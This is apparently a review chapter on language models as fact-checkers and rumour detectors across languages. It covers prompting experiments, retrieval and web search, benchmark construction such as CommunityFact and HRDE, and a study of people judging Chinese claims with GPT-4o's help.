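GLM4-9B became more accurate but worse calibrated. If its calibration errors are all overconfidence, as Guo and colleagues believe, and both measures cover the same claims, its average confidence must have risen by about 18 points while its accuracy rose by five. One plausible reason is that a model's verdict depends on the text it has just written, so five statements in favour of a verdict raise its confidence even if some are invented.

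Large models were not always better calibrated. With the simplest prompt, Llama 70B (27.1 points) and Qwen-2.5-72B (22.8) had the highest calibration errors. Solved examples appear to have helped both models. The paper reports changes of +2.44 and −0.71 points, respectively, but the differences between its columns are −2.56 and −5.71.

Calibration matters when an organisation uses a model's confidence to decide which verdicts a person should check, for example by accepting those above 90% confidence and sending the rest for review. If the organisation adds chain-of-thought prompting, many more wrong verdicts could pass the same threshold, even though overall accuracy has improved.

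### When higher accuracy hides a worse result

Chen and colleagues' comparison of five small models shows a different problem with chain-of-thought. They added "think step by step" to their prompts on three news datasets, one Chinese and two English. Across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy rose by an average of 4.8 points, but macro-F1 fell by an average of 2.3 points. Macro-F1 fell in nine of the 15 combinations.

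Macro-F1 can fall sharply even when accuracy rises or barely changes. Qwen's accuracy on FakeNewsNet rose from 65% to 83%, but its macro-F1 fell from 60% to 49%. On LTCR, GPT-3.5 lost only one point of accuracy but 12 points of macro-F1. This can happen when a model gives the more common label more often, as Vicuna did on FND23.

Adding solved examples to the prompt did not consistently improve results either, when Chen and colleagues tried between one and nine. Most of the models did worse with one example than with none, and GPT-3.5 and GLM tended to recover as the number increased. The researchers suggest that too few examples fail to convey the task. Another possible explanation is that a single example shows only one of the two labels, which might bias the answer.

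### Splitting a post's replies into stages

On social media, the prompt can also include what other users have written about a claim. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Rumors on Social Media?*, found that GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped sharply when a post had too many comments. Their method, LeRuD, needs no training data and works as follows:

1. It sorts the comments by time and divides them into stages of 100.
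2. At each stage, it gives the model the post and the next 100 comments.
3. It asks the model to judge the post by its writing style and by common sense, and then to look for rebuttals or conflicts in the comments.
4. The model answers "fake" or "real". All stages run in the same conversation, so later answers can build on earlier ones.
5. The answer at the last stage is the verdict.

An average post in their Weibo data has 816 comments and so needs nine stages. An average Twitter post has 232 and needs three.

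One false post claimed that Samsung had paid Apple a billion-dollar fine in coins, delivered by 30 trucks. When asked simply to verify it, GPT-3.5 replied that it could not check news events, but when asked about style and common sense, it called the story implausible and chose "fake". The question about rebuttals also changed the answer for a true report of a 47-vehicle pile-up in Shanxi. When asked simply to verify the news from the comments, the model answered "fake" because nobody had supplied evidence. When asked to look for conflicts, it described the commenters as shocked but not disputing the story, and answered "real".

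| Method | Twitter | Weibo |
|---|---|---|
| LeRuD | 94.0% | 98.1% |
| Without the question about style and common sense | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Without the question about rebuttals | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Without stages | 92.8% | 93.3% |
| Best trained detector | 90.8% | 94.1% |

The stages matter more on Weibo, where threads are longer. Removing them raises the error rate from 1.9% to 6.7%. Without the question about rebuttals, the model still finds 99% of the fake posts, but 12% of the posts it labels fake are real.

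The Weibo posts come with three and a half times as many comments as the Twitter posts, so the higher score on Weibo does not show that GPT-3.5 judges Chinese claims better than English ones. Liu and colleagues removed posts whose facts GPT-3.5 had already learned, 18.8% of those on Twitter and 4.3% on Weibo, and they suggest that it was trained on less Chinese news. It had to judge the remaining posts largely by their plausibility and by other people's reactions.

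The 98% may be inflated, since users often point out in the comments that a story has been debunked. This is less of a concern because LeRuD also beat the trained detectors when it saw only early comments. The researchers also chose the stage length of 100 based on results from the same two datasets, and they removed subjective posts, which may have been the hardest.

GPT-3.5 reached only 65% on CED, another Weibo collection, when Chen and colleagues gave it posts with comments. LeRuD's prompts are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because removing any one part of the method still left accuracy above 93%. Nobody has reported the accuracy with all the parts removed. Running LeRuD on CED would show how much of its success depends on the data.

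### One instruction, five models

The CED results also show how much a single instruction can matter. Chen and colleagues gave five models each post with its comments and a description of who had replied to whom. A second version of the prompt added an instruction to ignore comments unrelated to the news:

| Model | Plain prompt | With the added instruction | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
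| Mistral-7B (2023) | 76.25% | 66.60% | −9.65 |
| Qwen1.5-7B (2024) | 71.75% | 66.67% | −5.08 |
| ChatGLM3-6B (2023) | 57.53% | 56.13% | −1.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024 version) | 57.42% | 60.60% | +3.18 |
| Vicuna-7B (2023) | 48.48% | 56.44% | +7.96 |

Filtering out irrelevant comments lowered Mistral's score by almost ten points, possibly because Mistral also discarded short expressions of doubt, which are among the best clues to a rumour. The test set has roughly 680 posts, so chance could explain the smaller changes but probably not those of Mistral and Vicuna. Each score is the best of three prompt wordings, so results from a single wording can vary more than the table shows.

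Another prompt described the replies in formal graph terms, as nodes and edges. This lowered Qwen's accuracy by 16 points. It appears to have raised GPT-3.5's by 17 points, but the published accuracy and macro-F1 for GPT-3.5 are identical to Mistral's, so one pair may be a copying error.

### English instructions for claims in other languages

Someone checking a claim in Hindi can write the instructions in Hindi or English, or translate the claim into English first. The studies discussed here compare some of these options, but none changes only the language of the instructions. Qazi and colleagues come closest, but their English prompt also differed in role, checklist and format.

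Singhal, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Fact-Checking using LLMs*, used English instructions throughout. They tested five models on 500 X-Fact claims in each of five languages (Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Tamil). Half of the claims were true. With one prompt they asked directly for a verdict, and with another they told the model to reason step by step in English. In a third method, cross-lingual prompting, they first had the model work through what the claim meant and whether it was true, then included its answer in a second prompt to get the verdict.

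The researchers counted inconclusive replies as wrong. The first figure in each table cell is their accuracy score, averaged over the five languages. The second is accuracy on definite verdicts only, calculated from their counts.

| Model | Direct | Reasoning in English | Cross-lingual prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50%, 59% | 41%, 57% | 44%, 60% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 55%, 60% | 57%, 61% | 59%, 64% |
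| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 54%, 59% | 47%, 58% | 53%, 54% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 49%, 56% | 42%, 52% | 50%, 52% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 47%, 61% | 50%, 58% | 45%, 61% |

When GPT-3.5 reasoned in English, its accuracy fell by nine points, mostly because its inconclusive replies doubled to 29%. When it did give a verdict, it was nearly as accurate as before. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy rose by three points because it answered more often, but its verdicts became less reliable. The instructions may have contributed to the inconclusive replies, because every model was told to give "to-the-point responses" even when it was supposed to reason at length.

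Singhal and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three methods when averaged across all models, but the methods helped some models and hurt others. Only GPT-4o improved on both measures with cross-lingual prompting. A simpler technique, asking the direct question three times and taking the most common answer, worked best overall. It raised average accuracy from about 51% to 53% but required three times as many queries.

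The more important result for comparing languages is that the gap between them depended heavily on the prompt. With the direct question, GPT-4o scored 68% in Tamil and 42% in Spanish, a gap of 26 points. On the same claims, taking the majority of three answers widened GPT-4o's gap to 36 points, and cross-lingual prompting narrowed it to seven. A language gap measured with one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of the gap with another, as the vaccine questions in Spanish also showed.

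The researchers suggest that models do better in languages with less online text because that text is of higher quality. A simpler explanation is that the mix of claims differs by language. Claims with intermediate ratings, such as "mostly true" or "misleading", are hard for models to sort into true and false, and they make up 46% of the Spanish claims but only 7% of the Tamil ones.

### Translating the text first

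*SCRum-9* (Li, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2026) tested translation directly, although on a different task. The dataset has 7,516 replies to rumours on X in English, German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Russian and Hindi. The model has to identify each reply's stance, meaning whether it confirms, rejects, questions or merely comments on the rumour. This does not require knowing whether the rumour is true, so a reply that rejects a true rumour should still be labelled "rejecting".

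The main score is a weighted F2, which counts recall more heavily than precision:

$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{4 \times \text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

Confirming and rejecting each have a weight of 0.40, questioning 0.15 and commenting 0.05, because clear support or denial is most useful to a fact-checker.

Five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters received instructions in English and the reply in its original language. Most did best in English. Mistral-7B, for example, scored 0.50 in English but 0.33 in German and Hindi. Gemma-2-9B was the exception, scoring highest in Spanish (0.59) and lowest in Hindi (0.48).

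Translating the text into English with Google Translate generally improved the results in the other eight languages. Another prompt kept the text in its original language and added four unlabelled English examples with their translations, to help the model connect the two languages. This usually helped less than translation, but for Gemma it was better in all eight languages.

Adding four solved examples generally helped more than either method, even when the examples were in English. Translating the examples into the language of the reply usually helped further, though Gemma, one of the five models, did better with English examples in half of the languages.

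Disagreement among annotators also limits how high these scores can go. Annotators agreed on the stance only 55% of the time, and Li and colleagues found that many of the models' errors matched an annotator's second choice. Counting the second choice as correct raised Mistral's score on Polish replies from 0.39 to 0.50.

The benefit of translation into English may not extend to verdicts. To recognise stance, a model has to understand a short reply, which translation makes easier if the model reads English better than the original language. A verdict also depends on facts that translation can't supply, though an English version might help the model use what it learned from English text. Matching a new claim to an existing fact-check only requires the model to recognise that two texts make the same claim.

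Neither Li and colleagues nor Singhal and colleagues included Chinese. Zhang, Guo and Vlachos had earlier found that translation was unreliable for Chinese idioms, so translating first may not work as well for Weibo posts.

### What carries over to other models

The effect of chain-of-thought prompting on accuracy varies between tests. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by three points on CANDY's newer claims but lowered it by nine on the five languages from X-Fact. Llama models with 70 billion parameters gained five points in the first test and lost more than six in the second. The model versions differ slightly between the tests, but the answer formats differ too. CANDY allows only two verdicts, whereas the X-Fact test lets a model reply inconclusively and counts that as an error. A gain from chain-of-thought in one test is therefore not enough to assume a gain in another, even if the model version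 is the same.

The format effects are the most likely to generalize, because they follow from how researchers count answers. A prompt that names the options or restricts the reply to a few words leaves a model less room to hedge, and one that forces a choice prevents it from abstaining. But GPT-3.5 became more cautious with the fact-checker's instructions, so the size and direction of the change need checking. The evidence that asking a question works better than asserting a claim comes from one model and 200 claims, but phrasing prompts as questions takes no extra effort.

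Advice about reasoning and long inputs is more likely to be out of date. Leading models in 2026 usually reason before they answer, so an instruction to think step by step may add little. They also accept much longer inputs than GPT-3.5 did, so a thread of 816 comments may not have to be split into nine parts. LeRuD's question about rebuttals could still be useful, since it specifies what the model should look for.

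A retest needs more claims than many of these studies used. If exactly one of two prompts is right on 15% of claims, detecting a true difference of three points with 80% probability takes about 1,300 claims in each language. With the 500 per language that Singhal and colleagues used, a retest could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more. Most of the average gains from prompting in CANDY are smaller than that.

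## Experiments with web search and supplied evidence

Retrieval can supply facts that rewording the prompt cannot, such as what the police in Jilin found. Some researchers skip the search and give the model the right document along with the claim. Scores are usually much higher with evidence than in closed-input tests, but some tests with evidence require the model to find and weigh sources, while others only require it to copy a verdict that a journalist has already reached.

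### How CommunityFact was built

Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *CommunityFact*, tested ten models on recent claims from X. Their source was Community Notes, short corrections that volunteers write for misleading posts. X displays a note publicly only after contributors with diverse viewpoints have rated it helpful. The researchers turned notes into test claims as follows:

1. They took notes written in 2025 that had the status "helpful" in an archive from March 2026. They kept the latest one for each post and removed notes about pictures or videos.
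2. They kept the five most common languages: English, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish and French.
3. GPT-5.5 (2026) sorted the notes into politics, finance and other, and the researchers dropped the last group.
4. They looked up the original posts and kept those in the same language as the note, which left 11,545 pairs.
5. GPT-5.5 extracted claims that a reader can understand without seeing the post. It labelled a claim false if the post made it and the note refuted it, and true if the note asserted or confirmed it.
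6. A second pass checked the claims and labels against the post and the note.

This produced 15,992 claims, 9,970 of them true. In an example from the instructions to GPT-5.5, a post claimed that the bank JPMorgan had filed a report on 27 December 2025 disclosing $4.875 billion in unrealised losses on silver. The note stated that no such filing existed and that the latest one, from 8 December, did not mention silver. The post and note yield a false claim about the losses and a true claim about the 8 December filing.

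As in this example, the false claims come from misleading posts, while many of the true ones come from corrections. The two kinds may differ in tone, which a model could use to tell them apart without checking any facts. The researchers told GPT-5.5 to write both at the same level of detail, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

In an audit of 361 claims, the labels matched an independent judgement 90.3% of the time. Some disagreements concerned contested matters such as the status of Kashmir, and in others GPT-5.5 had made the claim more specific than the post. Even a perfect fact-checker might therefore score only about 90%.

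CommunityFact does not include Chinese and has no public health category. The instructions for sorting the notes use a declaration by the World Health Organization as an example of "other". The claims also differ between languages, so a difference in scores between them has the same possible causes as in FactSpan. The test set consists of the 3,578 most recent claims, with about 500 political claims per language but only 106 French and 127 Japanese claims about finance.

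### Reasoning and web search in CommunityFact

The models received each claim with its date and had to answer "True" or "False". The table gives macro-F1 for seven of the ten models. The last column shows the results when the prompt also included the links from the Community Note.

| Model | Claim only | With reasoning | With web search | With search and the note's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 (2026) | 53.85 | 71.58 | 83.80 | 85.77 |
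| Gemini-2.5-Flash (2025) | 68.01 | 66.97 | 78.13 | 77.46 |
| GPT-5-nano (2025) | 38.09 | 54.81 | 75.59 | 77.07 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 65.68 | 61.15 | | |
| Qwen3-14B (2025) | 62.83 | 58.92 | | |
| Aya-Expanse-32B (2024) | 69.93 | | | |
| Ministral-8B (2024) | 36.74 | | | |

Given only the claim, GPT-5-nano and Ministral-8B did no better than a program that always answered "true", which would score about 38.6. Aya-Expanse-32B, an older open model, did best without evidence or reasoning.

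Reasoning had mixed effects. It raised Grok-4.3's score by 18 points and GPT-5-nano's by 17, but both had started low. It lowered the scores of both Qwen3 models by about four points, with declines in 19 of the 20 combinations of model, language and domain. This fits the results from CANDY, where reasoning without evidence did not make up for missing facts.

Web search helped all three systems that had it. It added 12 points for Grok-4.3 if the reasoning mode stayed on during searches and 30 if it did not, but the paper does not make clear which was the case. Some of the gain may come from finding the correction itself, because Grok cited social platforms heavily, the notes are public on X, and the paper mentions no step to exclude them from the search results.

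Large differences remained between languages and domains. GPT-5-nano with search scored 59.45 on French finance but 83.62 on Japanese finance. These are small groups of claims, but a gap of 24 points is too large to put down to chance. Part of it comes from the claims, since Aya-Expanse-32B had a gap of 19 points between the same two groups without any search. But search also helped less in French:

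| Model | French finance: reasoning, then search | Japanese finance: reasoning, then search |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 76.69, 77.02 | 78.48, 92.49 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.51, 68.18 | 78.48, 92.37 |
| GPT-5-nano | 52.56, 59.45 | 61.80, 83.62 |

Perhaps the relevant French sources were harder to find, or the French claims depended on details that remain debatable even with the source available. One French claim is that self-employed people in France pay nothing towards their pensions or social security, while one Japanese claim is that agriculture is not a primary industry.

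Every model with search had a higher overall score than every model without it, as Singh and colleagues conclude, but this does not hold for every combination of language and domain. On French finance, the small Aya-Expanse-8B scored 65.5 without evidence, six points more than GPT-5-nano with search. English was not the easiest language for search. Grok-4.3 scored higher in Japanese than in any other language in both domains.

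### Why the note's links helped two systems

To find out whether the systems consult the same sources as people do, the researchers compared the websites each system cited with those in the Community Notes. They expressed the overlap as a ratio with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Overlap, own search | Overlap, with the note's links | Links cited per claim | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 21.9, then 13.9 | +1.97 |
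| GPT-5-nano | 0.13 | 0.56 | 1.0, then 1.4 | +1.48 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.04 | 0.02 | 3.8, then 2.5 | −0.67 |

The two systems that used the suggested websites improved significantly, while Gemini's small decline could be due to chance. Singh and colleagues infer that the gains came from the choice of sources. GPT-5-nano had cited nothing for almost half of the claims, and the links gave it sources to consult. Grok-4.3 had cited about 22 pages per claim, and the links seem to have made its search more selective. Gemini cited fewer pages than before but did not switch to the suggested websites.

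This explanation is plausible, but three systems are too few to establish it. A model can also raise its overlap by repeating the links in its prompt without reading the pages. The measure may also be unfair to Gemini, because many of its citations led to Google search pages, which don't show what websites it used. In any case, the gains of one to two points are much smaller than those from search itself.

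### Political claims with and without the fact-check

The researchers behind *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* gave 15 models the same 6,137 PolitiFact claims, which date from 2007 to 2024. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings or answer that they had too little information. Some could search the web. In a further condition, the prompt included six summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database of 24,451. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

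| Model | Claim only | Web search | Six summaries | Summaries and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024; search version 2025) | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024; search version 2025) | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.25 | | 0.89 | |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 0.14 | | 0.38 | |

Reasoning made little difference here. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31, compared with 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's o1 scored 0.38, the highest score of any model given only the claim. A reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly lower than the standard version.

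Search helped only the OpenAI models. The Gemini models almost never cited a page, and their scores fell when they had search. GPT-4o with search cited a page in 64% of its answers, and 46% linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim it was judging. Much of its improvement from 0.26 to 0.76 therefore probably comes from finding PolitiFact's published verdict. Its accuracy on the claims for which it did not find that article would better measure its own ability to judge.

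The summaries make the task even easier because each one ends with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the six for 98% of the claims, and usually ranked first. A score of 0.90 therefore mostly shows that a model can recognise the matching summary and copy its rating, which Llama 3.2 3B often failed to do.

GPT-4o mini did worse with summaries and search together than with the summaries alone. The search results may have made it less likely to use the answer already in its prompt, but the version with search is also a different release of the model, which could also explain the drop. GPT-4o with both kinds of evidence correctly labelled only 64% of the claims rated "Pants on Fire". It seems to have labelled many of the others "False", which lowers macro-F1 even though the difference between the two labels matters little to most readers.

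When the database search missed the right summary, the models often gave a rating anyway instead of answering that there was too little information. Some models may have learned the answer in training, but an organisation still can't rely on the model to report a failed search.

Users checking political claims may also care which sources a system prefers. The websites that the OpenAI models cited had mostly high reliability ratings but leaned left, based on the political affiliation of the Twitter users who share them. The pattern remained when PolitiFact, the most cited site, was excluded. It may reflect a bias in the search or a difference in which outlets publish reliable fact-checks, but the study's results can't separate the two.

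### Is finding a fact-check the same as detecting misinformation?

Rumours often return, and a professional fact-checker's verdict is usually better than a model's guess. When an old rumour appears in a family chat, it hardly matters to the reader whether the system worked out the answer or looked it up. A system that brings existing fact-checks to more people is therefore useful even if it never judges a claim itself.

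But such a system depends on a fact-checker having already checked the claim. A search for the Jilin killings before the police statement would have found little except the story itself. The PolitiFact claims were nearly all old when the models judged them, and the researchers acknowledge that performance on breaking news may be worse. High scores on a fact-checker's archive are thus good evidence that a system can find and match verdicts, but weak evidence that it can assess a new claim. Such a system also inherits the fact-checkers' mistakes and their neglect of some languages and subjects.

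Singh and colleagues similarly write of their own experiment that most of the verification is already done once a helpful Community Note exists. They propose, but have not yet built, a small model trained on past claims and the sources that people found for them, which would suggest where to look when a new claim appears.

A stricter test would exclude fact-checking websites and everything published after the claim, leaving the model only the kind of evidence a journalist would have had at the time. This would probably lower the scores considerably. It would also be unrealistic for rumours that have already been debunked, so a full evaluation would need to test models both with and without these sources.

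### A missing fact or a missing source

A model may misjudge a claim about Africa because it never learned the relevant fact or because a search found no source that reports it. Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) help to distinguish these cases in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*. They collected 100 statements from each of six regions, half of them false statements from fact-checks by the news agency AFP and half true statements from regional news outlets. They counted Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South.

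The models judged each statement alone, then with access to Wikipedia, and finally with the article from which the statement came. For false statements, this article was the AFP fact-check. These are the accuracies, with "unclear" counted as wrong:

| Model | Statement only: North, South | Wikipedia: North, South | Correct article: North, South |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 74.7%, 55.3% | 42.3%, 23.3% | 99.7%, 97.7% |
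| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 92.0%, 77.7% | 63.0%, 34.0% | 99.0%, 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 89.0%, 75.3% | 88.3%, 72.0% | 99.7%, 98.3% |

When the models were given the correct article, the regional gap almost disappeared, so they had no particular difficulty understanding Southern claims. With access to Wikipedia, the gap widened from 14 to 29 points for Claude and from 14 to 16 for Llama. GPT-4o's gap stayed at 19 points, although its accuracy on Southern claims fell by more than half.

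Coelho and colleagues describe GPT-4o and Claude with Wikipedia as worse than random guessing. Their counts of right, wrong and unclear answers give a different impression:

| Model | Statement only: right, wrong, unclear | Wikipedia: right, wrong, unclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 390, 26, 184 | 197, 7, 396 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 509, 42, 49 | 291, 24, 285 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 493, 100, 7 | 481, 95, 24 |

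The definite verdicts were at least as accurate with Wikipedia as without it, at 97% for GPT-4o, 92% for Claude and 84% for Llama. The main change for GPT-4o and Claude was that they gave fewer definite verdicts. They may have withheld verdicts they would otherwise have given from memory because there was no matching Wikipedia passage. This still fails a user who wants an answer, but it calls for a different remedy than false information would.

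The wider gap is probably due in part to Wikipedia's coverage, because an encyclopedia contains few of the local events reported in daily news, and perhaps even fewer from the South. The models also searched poorly. To check whether Vladimir Putin had criticised the lifestyle of "rich Africans", GPT-4o requested two sections of his Wikipedia page that did not exist, "Controversies" and "Racism and xenophobia". It then retrieved the section on his public image and correctly answered "false", but it had consulted no African source and apparently nothing about the alleged quotation.

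Training on more African news might improve results when a model is given only the statement. A search system needs access to African news archives and fact-checkers, and a newer model with the same poor sources might gain little. The experiment tested only Wikipedia, so it cannot show how much better an open web search would do.

### What searches tend to find

Even when the right fact-check exists, a search may rank other fact-checks above it. Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, studied this with 1,239 social media posts and a multilingual collection of fact-checked claims. They used embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search returns the claims whose lists are closest to the post's.

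The better of two embedding models ranked a matching fact-checked claim first for only 38.8% of the posts, but had one among the first 20 for 88.5%. The similarity scores of wrong first results largely overlapped with those of correct ones, so discarding low-scoring matches would not reliably remove the wrong ones. Having an LLM judge which results were relevant raised the share of correct first results to 63.1% with Qwen3-8B (2025), but left it almost unchanged with Llama 3.1 8B (2024).

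The search results overrepresented some topics. COVID-19 and vaccines were the topic of 23.0% of the posts but 49.5% of the retrieved claims, while politics accounted for 22.4% of the posts and 8.7% of the claims. A user checking a political rumour could therefore get a fact-check about vaccines. However, Vykopal and colleagues note that the collection may contain disproportionately many fact-checks on prominent topics. Comparing the topics of the retrieved claims with those of the whole collection would show how much of the imbalance comes from the search.

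Poor data also caused errors. The item that appeared most often among the first 20 results was a fragment of computer code stored as a claim, which came up 159 times. Bare links to Facebook, Instagram and Google Drive were also common. Removing such entries is an easy improvement that doesn't require a better model.

Language also affects how search results are ranked. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) reports a strong preference for English documents in a multilingual search system, sometimes even over documents in the language of the query. The system was also noticeably worse at matching queries to documents across Korean, Japanese and Chinese than within one of these languages. A Chinese query might therefore miss a relevant Japanese report and return a less relevant English one.

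The model that reads the search results can also introduce bias. According to *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025), models tend to cite documents in English or in the language of the question, sometimes over more relevant documents in other languages. If a rumour spreads from Taiwan to France, a model asked about it in French may overlook the best evidence if that evidence is in Chinese.

Vykopal and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the language of the instructions, which none of the prompting studies had done. Their models had to decide whether a fact-checked claim was relevant to a post. When the claim and post were in the same language, the models scored an average of 4.0 macro-F1 points lower with the simplest instructions in that language than in English, but 2.0 points higher when the instructions included a description of the task.

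Models usually scored lower with Chinese instructions than with English ones. With the simplest prompt, Chinese instructions lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 18.4 points, although Qwen's developer is Chinese. The average loss over all four prompts was 7.3 points, while Gemma3-27B (2025) gained 2.8. None of the posts or claims was in Chinese, so the results are weak evidence of how models would perform with Chinese instructions on a Chinese rumour.

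### When the right evidence is not enough

A language gap can remain even after the search has succeeded. Shah gave two small models claims in English, German, Greek and Romanian with the relevant fact-checking article. Another model had first removed sentences that stated or strongly implied the verdict, so the two models had to reach it from the remaining evidence. The share of correct verdicts was as follows:

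| Model | English | German | Greek | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 80.0% | 70.5% | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) | 58.4% | 63.7% | 46.8% | 34.2% |

Llama failed on most Greek and Romanian claims even when given the right article. Translating the claims into English raised its accuracy to 64.2% for Greek and 50.5% for Romanian, so language was a large part of the problem. The claims differ between languages, which may explain some of the rest. The German scores are doubtful because they correspond to whole numbers out of 190 claims, but only 109 German claims are labelled "refuted", the only verdict that Shah counts as correct.

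These results differ sharply from those of Coelho and colleagues, whose models were almost always right when given the correct article. Those models were larger, and the articles still contained the verdict. Testing with the verdict removed from the same articles would show which difference matters more.

Shah also deliberately damaged the evidence. Deleting the most relevant sentences lowered Llama's accuracy in English from 80.0% to 55.8%, and altering facts in such sentences lowered it to 22.1%. Searches that return doctored pages are therefore a concern. If the altered article no longer contradicts the claim, a model that relies on it has read its evidence correctly, so the model also needs a way to judge whether the source is trustworthy, for instance by comparing it with others.

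More searching does not necessarily improve accuracy. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) found that accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when a system had to search full document collections. Letting the system search in several steps changed what the judging model read but did not restore the lost accuracy. The study also found that the same request could receive different verdicts on different runs, so a single run is a poor basis for comparing two search methods.

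A citation does not prove that the model used the source. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models with search checked fact sheets that contained an outdated line. Their citations were unfaithful to the source in 1.4% of cases when they judged the sheet correctly and in 58% when they did not. Readers may trust a wrong verdict more because it has a link, even though the linked page may not support it.

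### A database for Chinese health rumours

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HRDE*, built a retrieval system for the combination that CommunityFact lacks, Chinese and public health. HRDE draws on 358,114 documents from 19 websites and professional organisations that the researchers consider trustworthy, and it adds new documents daily. It handles a claim in these steps:

1. It searches the documents both by keyword and by embedding, and splits long articles into passages.
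2. A small model, Qwen1.5-4B (2024), writes an answer without seeing any evidence.
3. HRDE ranks the passages by their similarity to this answer. It discards weak matches and keeps up to five passages.
4. A larger model, Qwen1.5-14B (2024), reads the claim and these passages, and answers "rumour", "not rumour" or "not related to health", with an explanation and references.
5. If no passage is similar enough, the larger model answers from its own knowledge.

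Ranking passages by their similarity to a draft answer helps because a passage that refutes a rumour may resemble another refutation more than the rumour itself. But if the draft is wrong, the ranking may favour passages that seem to confirm it.

The researchers fine-tuned both models on examples of rumour detection and general medical questions. They then tested the larger model with and without fine-tuning and retrieval on 2,500 items:

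| Version of Qwen1.5-14B | Accuracy on valid answers | Valid answers | Correct answers, share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.4% | 62.7% | 36.0% |
| With retrieval | 56.8% | 82.8% | 47.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 89.6% | 100% | 89.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval (HRDE) | 91.0% | 100% | 91.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that retrieval alone did not help, possibly because the documents misled the untrained model. But the last column, calculated from their figures, shows an improvement of 11 points, because the model produced a usable answer more often. Fine-tuning had a far larger effect, and adding retrieval to the fine-tuned model gained only 1.4 points. HRDE also outperformed GPT-4 (2023), which scored 88.2% with the same retrieval system.

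These scores are a poor guide to performance on real rumours because GPT-3.5 wrote the test items. It used health questions people posted online to write both the rumours and the answers that serve as "not rumour". In the full dataset, the rumours average 194 characters and the answers 606, so a program that only measured length might separate many of them. As with the Chinese news in LTCR, the model may have learned such differences during fine-tuning instead of medical knowledge. The small gain from retrieval may therefore not reflect its value for rumours that people actually spread. The claims from Tencent's fact-checking platform would be a better test if the database did not contain Tencent's own verdicts on them.

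## How people and platforms use the models' verdicts

A benchmark scores only the model's verdict, but in practice people also choose which claims to ask about and whether to believe the answer. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, as described by the University of Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10%. Among people under 35 it was about one in six, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. These figures cover all use of chatbots for news, so they don't measure how many people use them to check claims.

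### Judging Chinese claims with GPT-4o's help

Guo and colleagues had 48 people judge 140 claims from CANDY. Half of the claims dated from before GPT-4o's November 2023 cut-off and half from after it, with ten per domain in each period. The participants were primary-school pupils, middle-school pupils, undergraduates and master's students, 12 of each. In each group, three judged the claims alone, three could search with Baidu (a Chinese search engine), three used GPT-4o, and three used GPT-4o with web search. Each cell gives accuracy on the older claims, then on the newer ones. The last column gives averages calculated from the other columns.

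| Condition | Primary school | Middle school | Undergraduates | Master's students | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58.3%, 61.7% | 65.7%, 66.3% | 71.7%, 72.3% | 73.0%, 72.7% | 67.2%, 68.3% |
| Baidu | 68.7%, 72.3% | 76.3%, 76.0% | 82.3%, 79.7% | 85.7%, 82.0% | 78.3%, 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 79.3%, 74.3% | 82.0%, 77.7% | 84.7%, 78.7% | 85.0%, 82.7% | 82.8%, 78.4% |
| GPT-4o with search | 81.0%, 76.7% | 82.7%, 79.3% | 86.7%, 85.0% | 87.7%, 86.7% | 84.5%, 81.9% |

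GPT-4o alone scored 78% on the older claims and 71% on the newer ones. Primary-school pupils who used it scored 79.3% on the older claims, better than the model by less than one claim per pupil. This is about what one would expect if they mostly copied its verdicts.

The master's students contributed more. On newer claims they reached 82.7% accuracy with GPT-4o, 11.7 points above the model alone and about 10 above the students who worked alone. The model alone was wrong on 29% of these claims, so if it gave the students the same verdicts as in the test without people, they must have rejected at least 40% of its wrong ones.

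Three people per cell are too few to compare levels of education, however. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, which is an assumption, the margin of error for a single cell is

$$4.30 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 12 \text{ points}$$

where 4.30 is the multiplier for a 95% interval based on three people. Pooling the four groups gives 12 people per condition, and a margin of about four points for the difference between two conditions. The gains from Baidu or GPT-4o over working alone were 9 to 16 points, so they are probably real.

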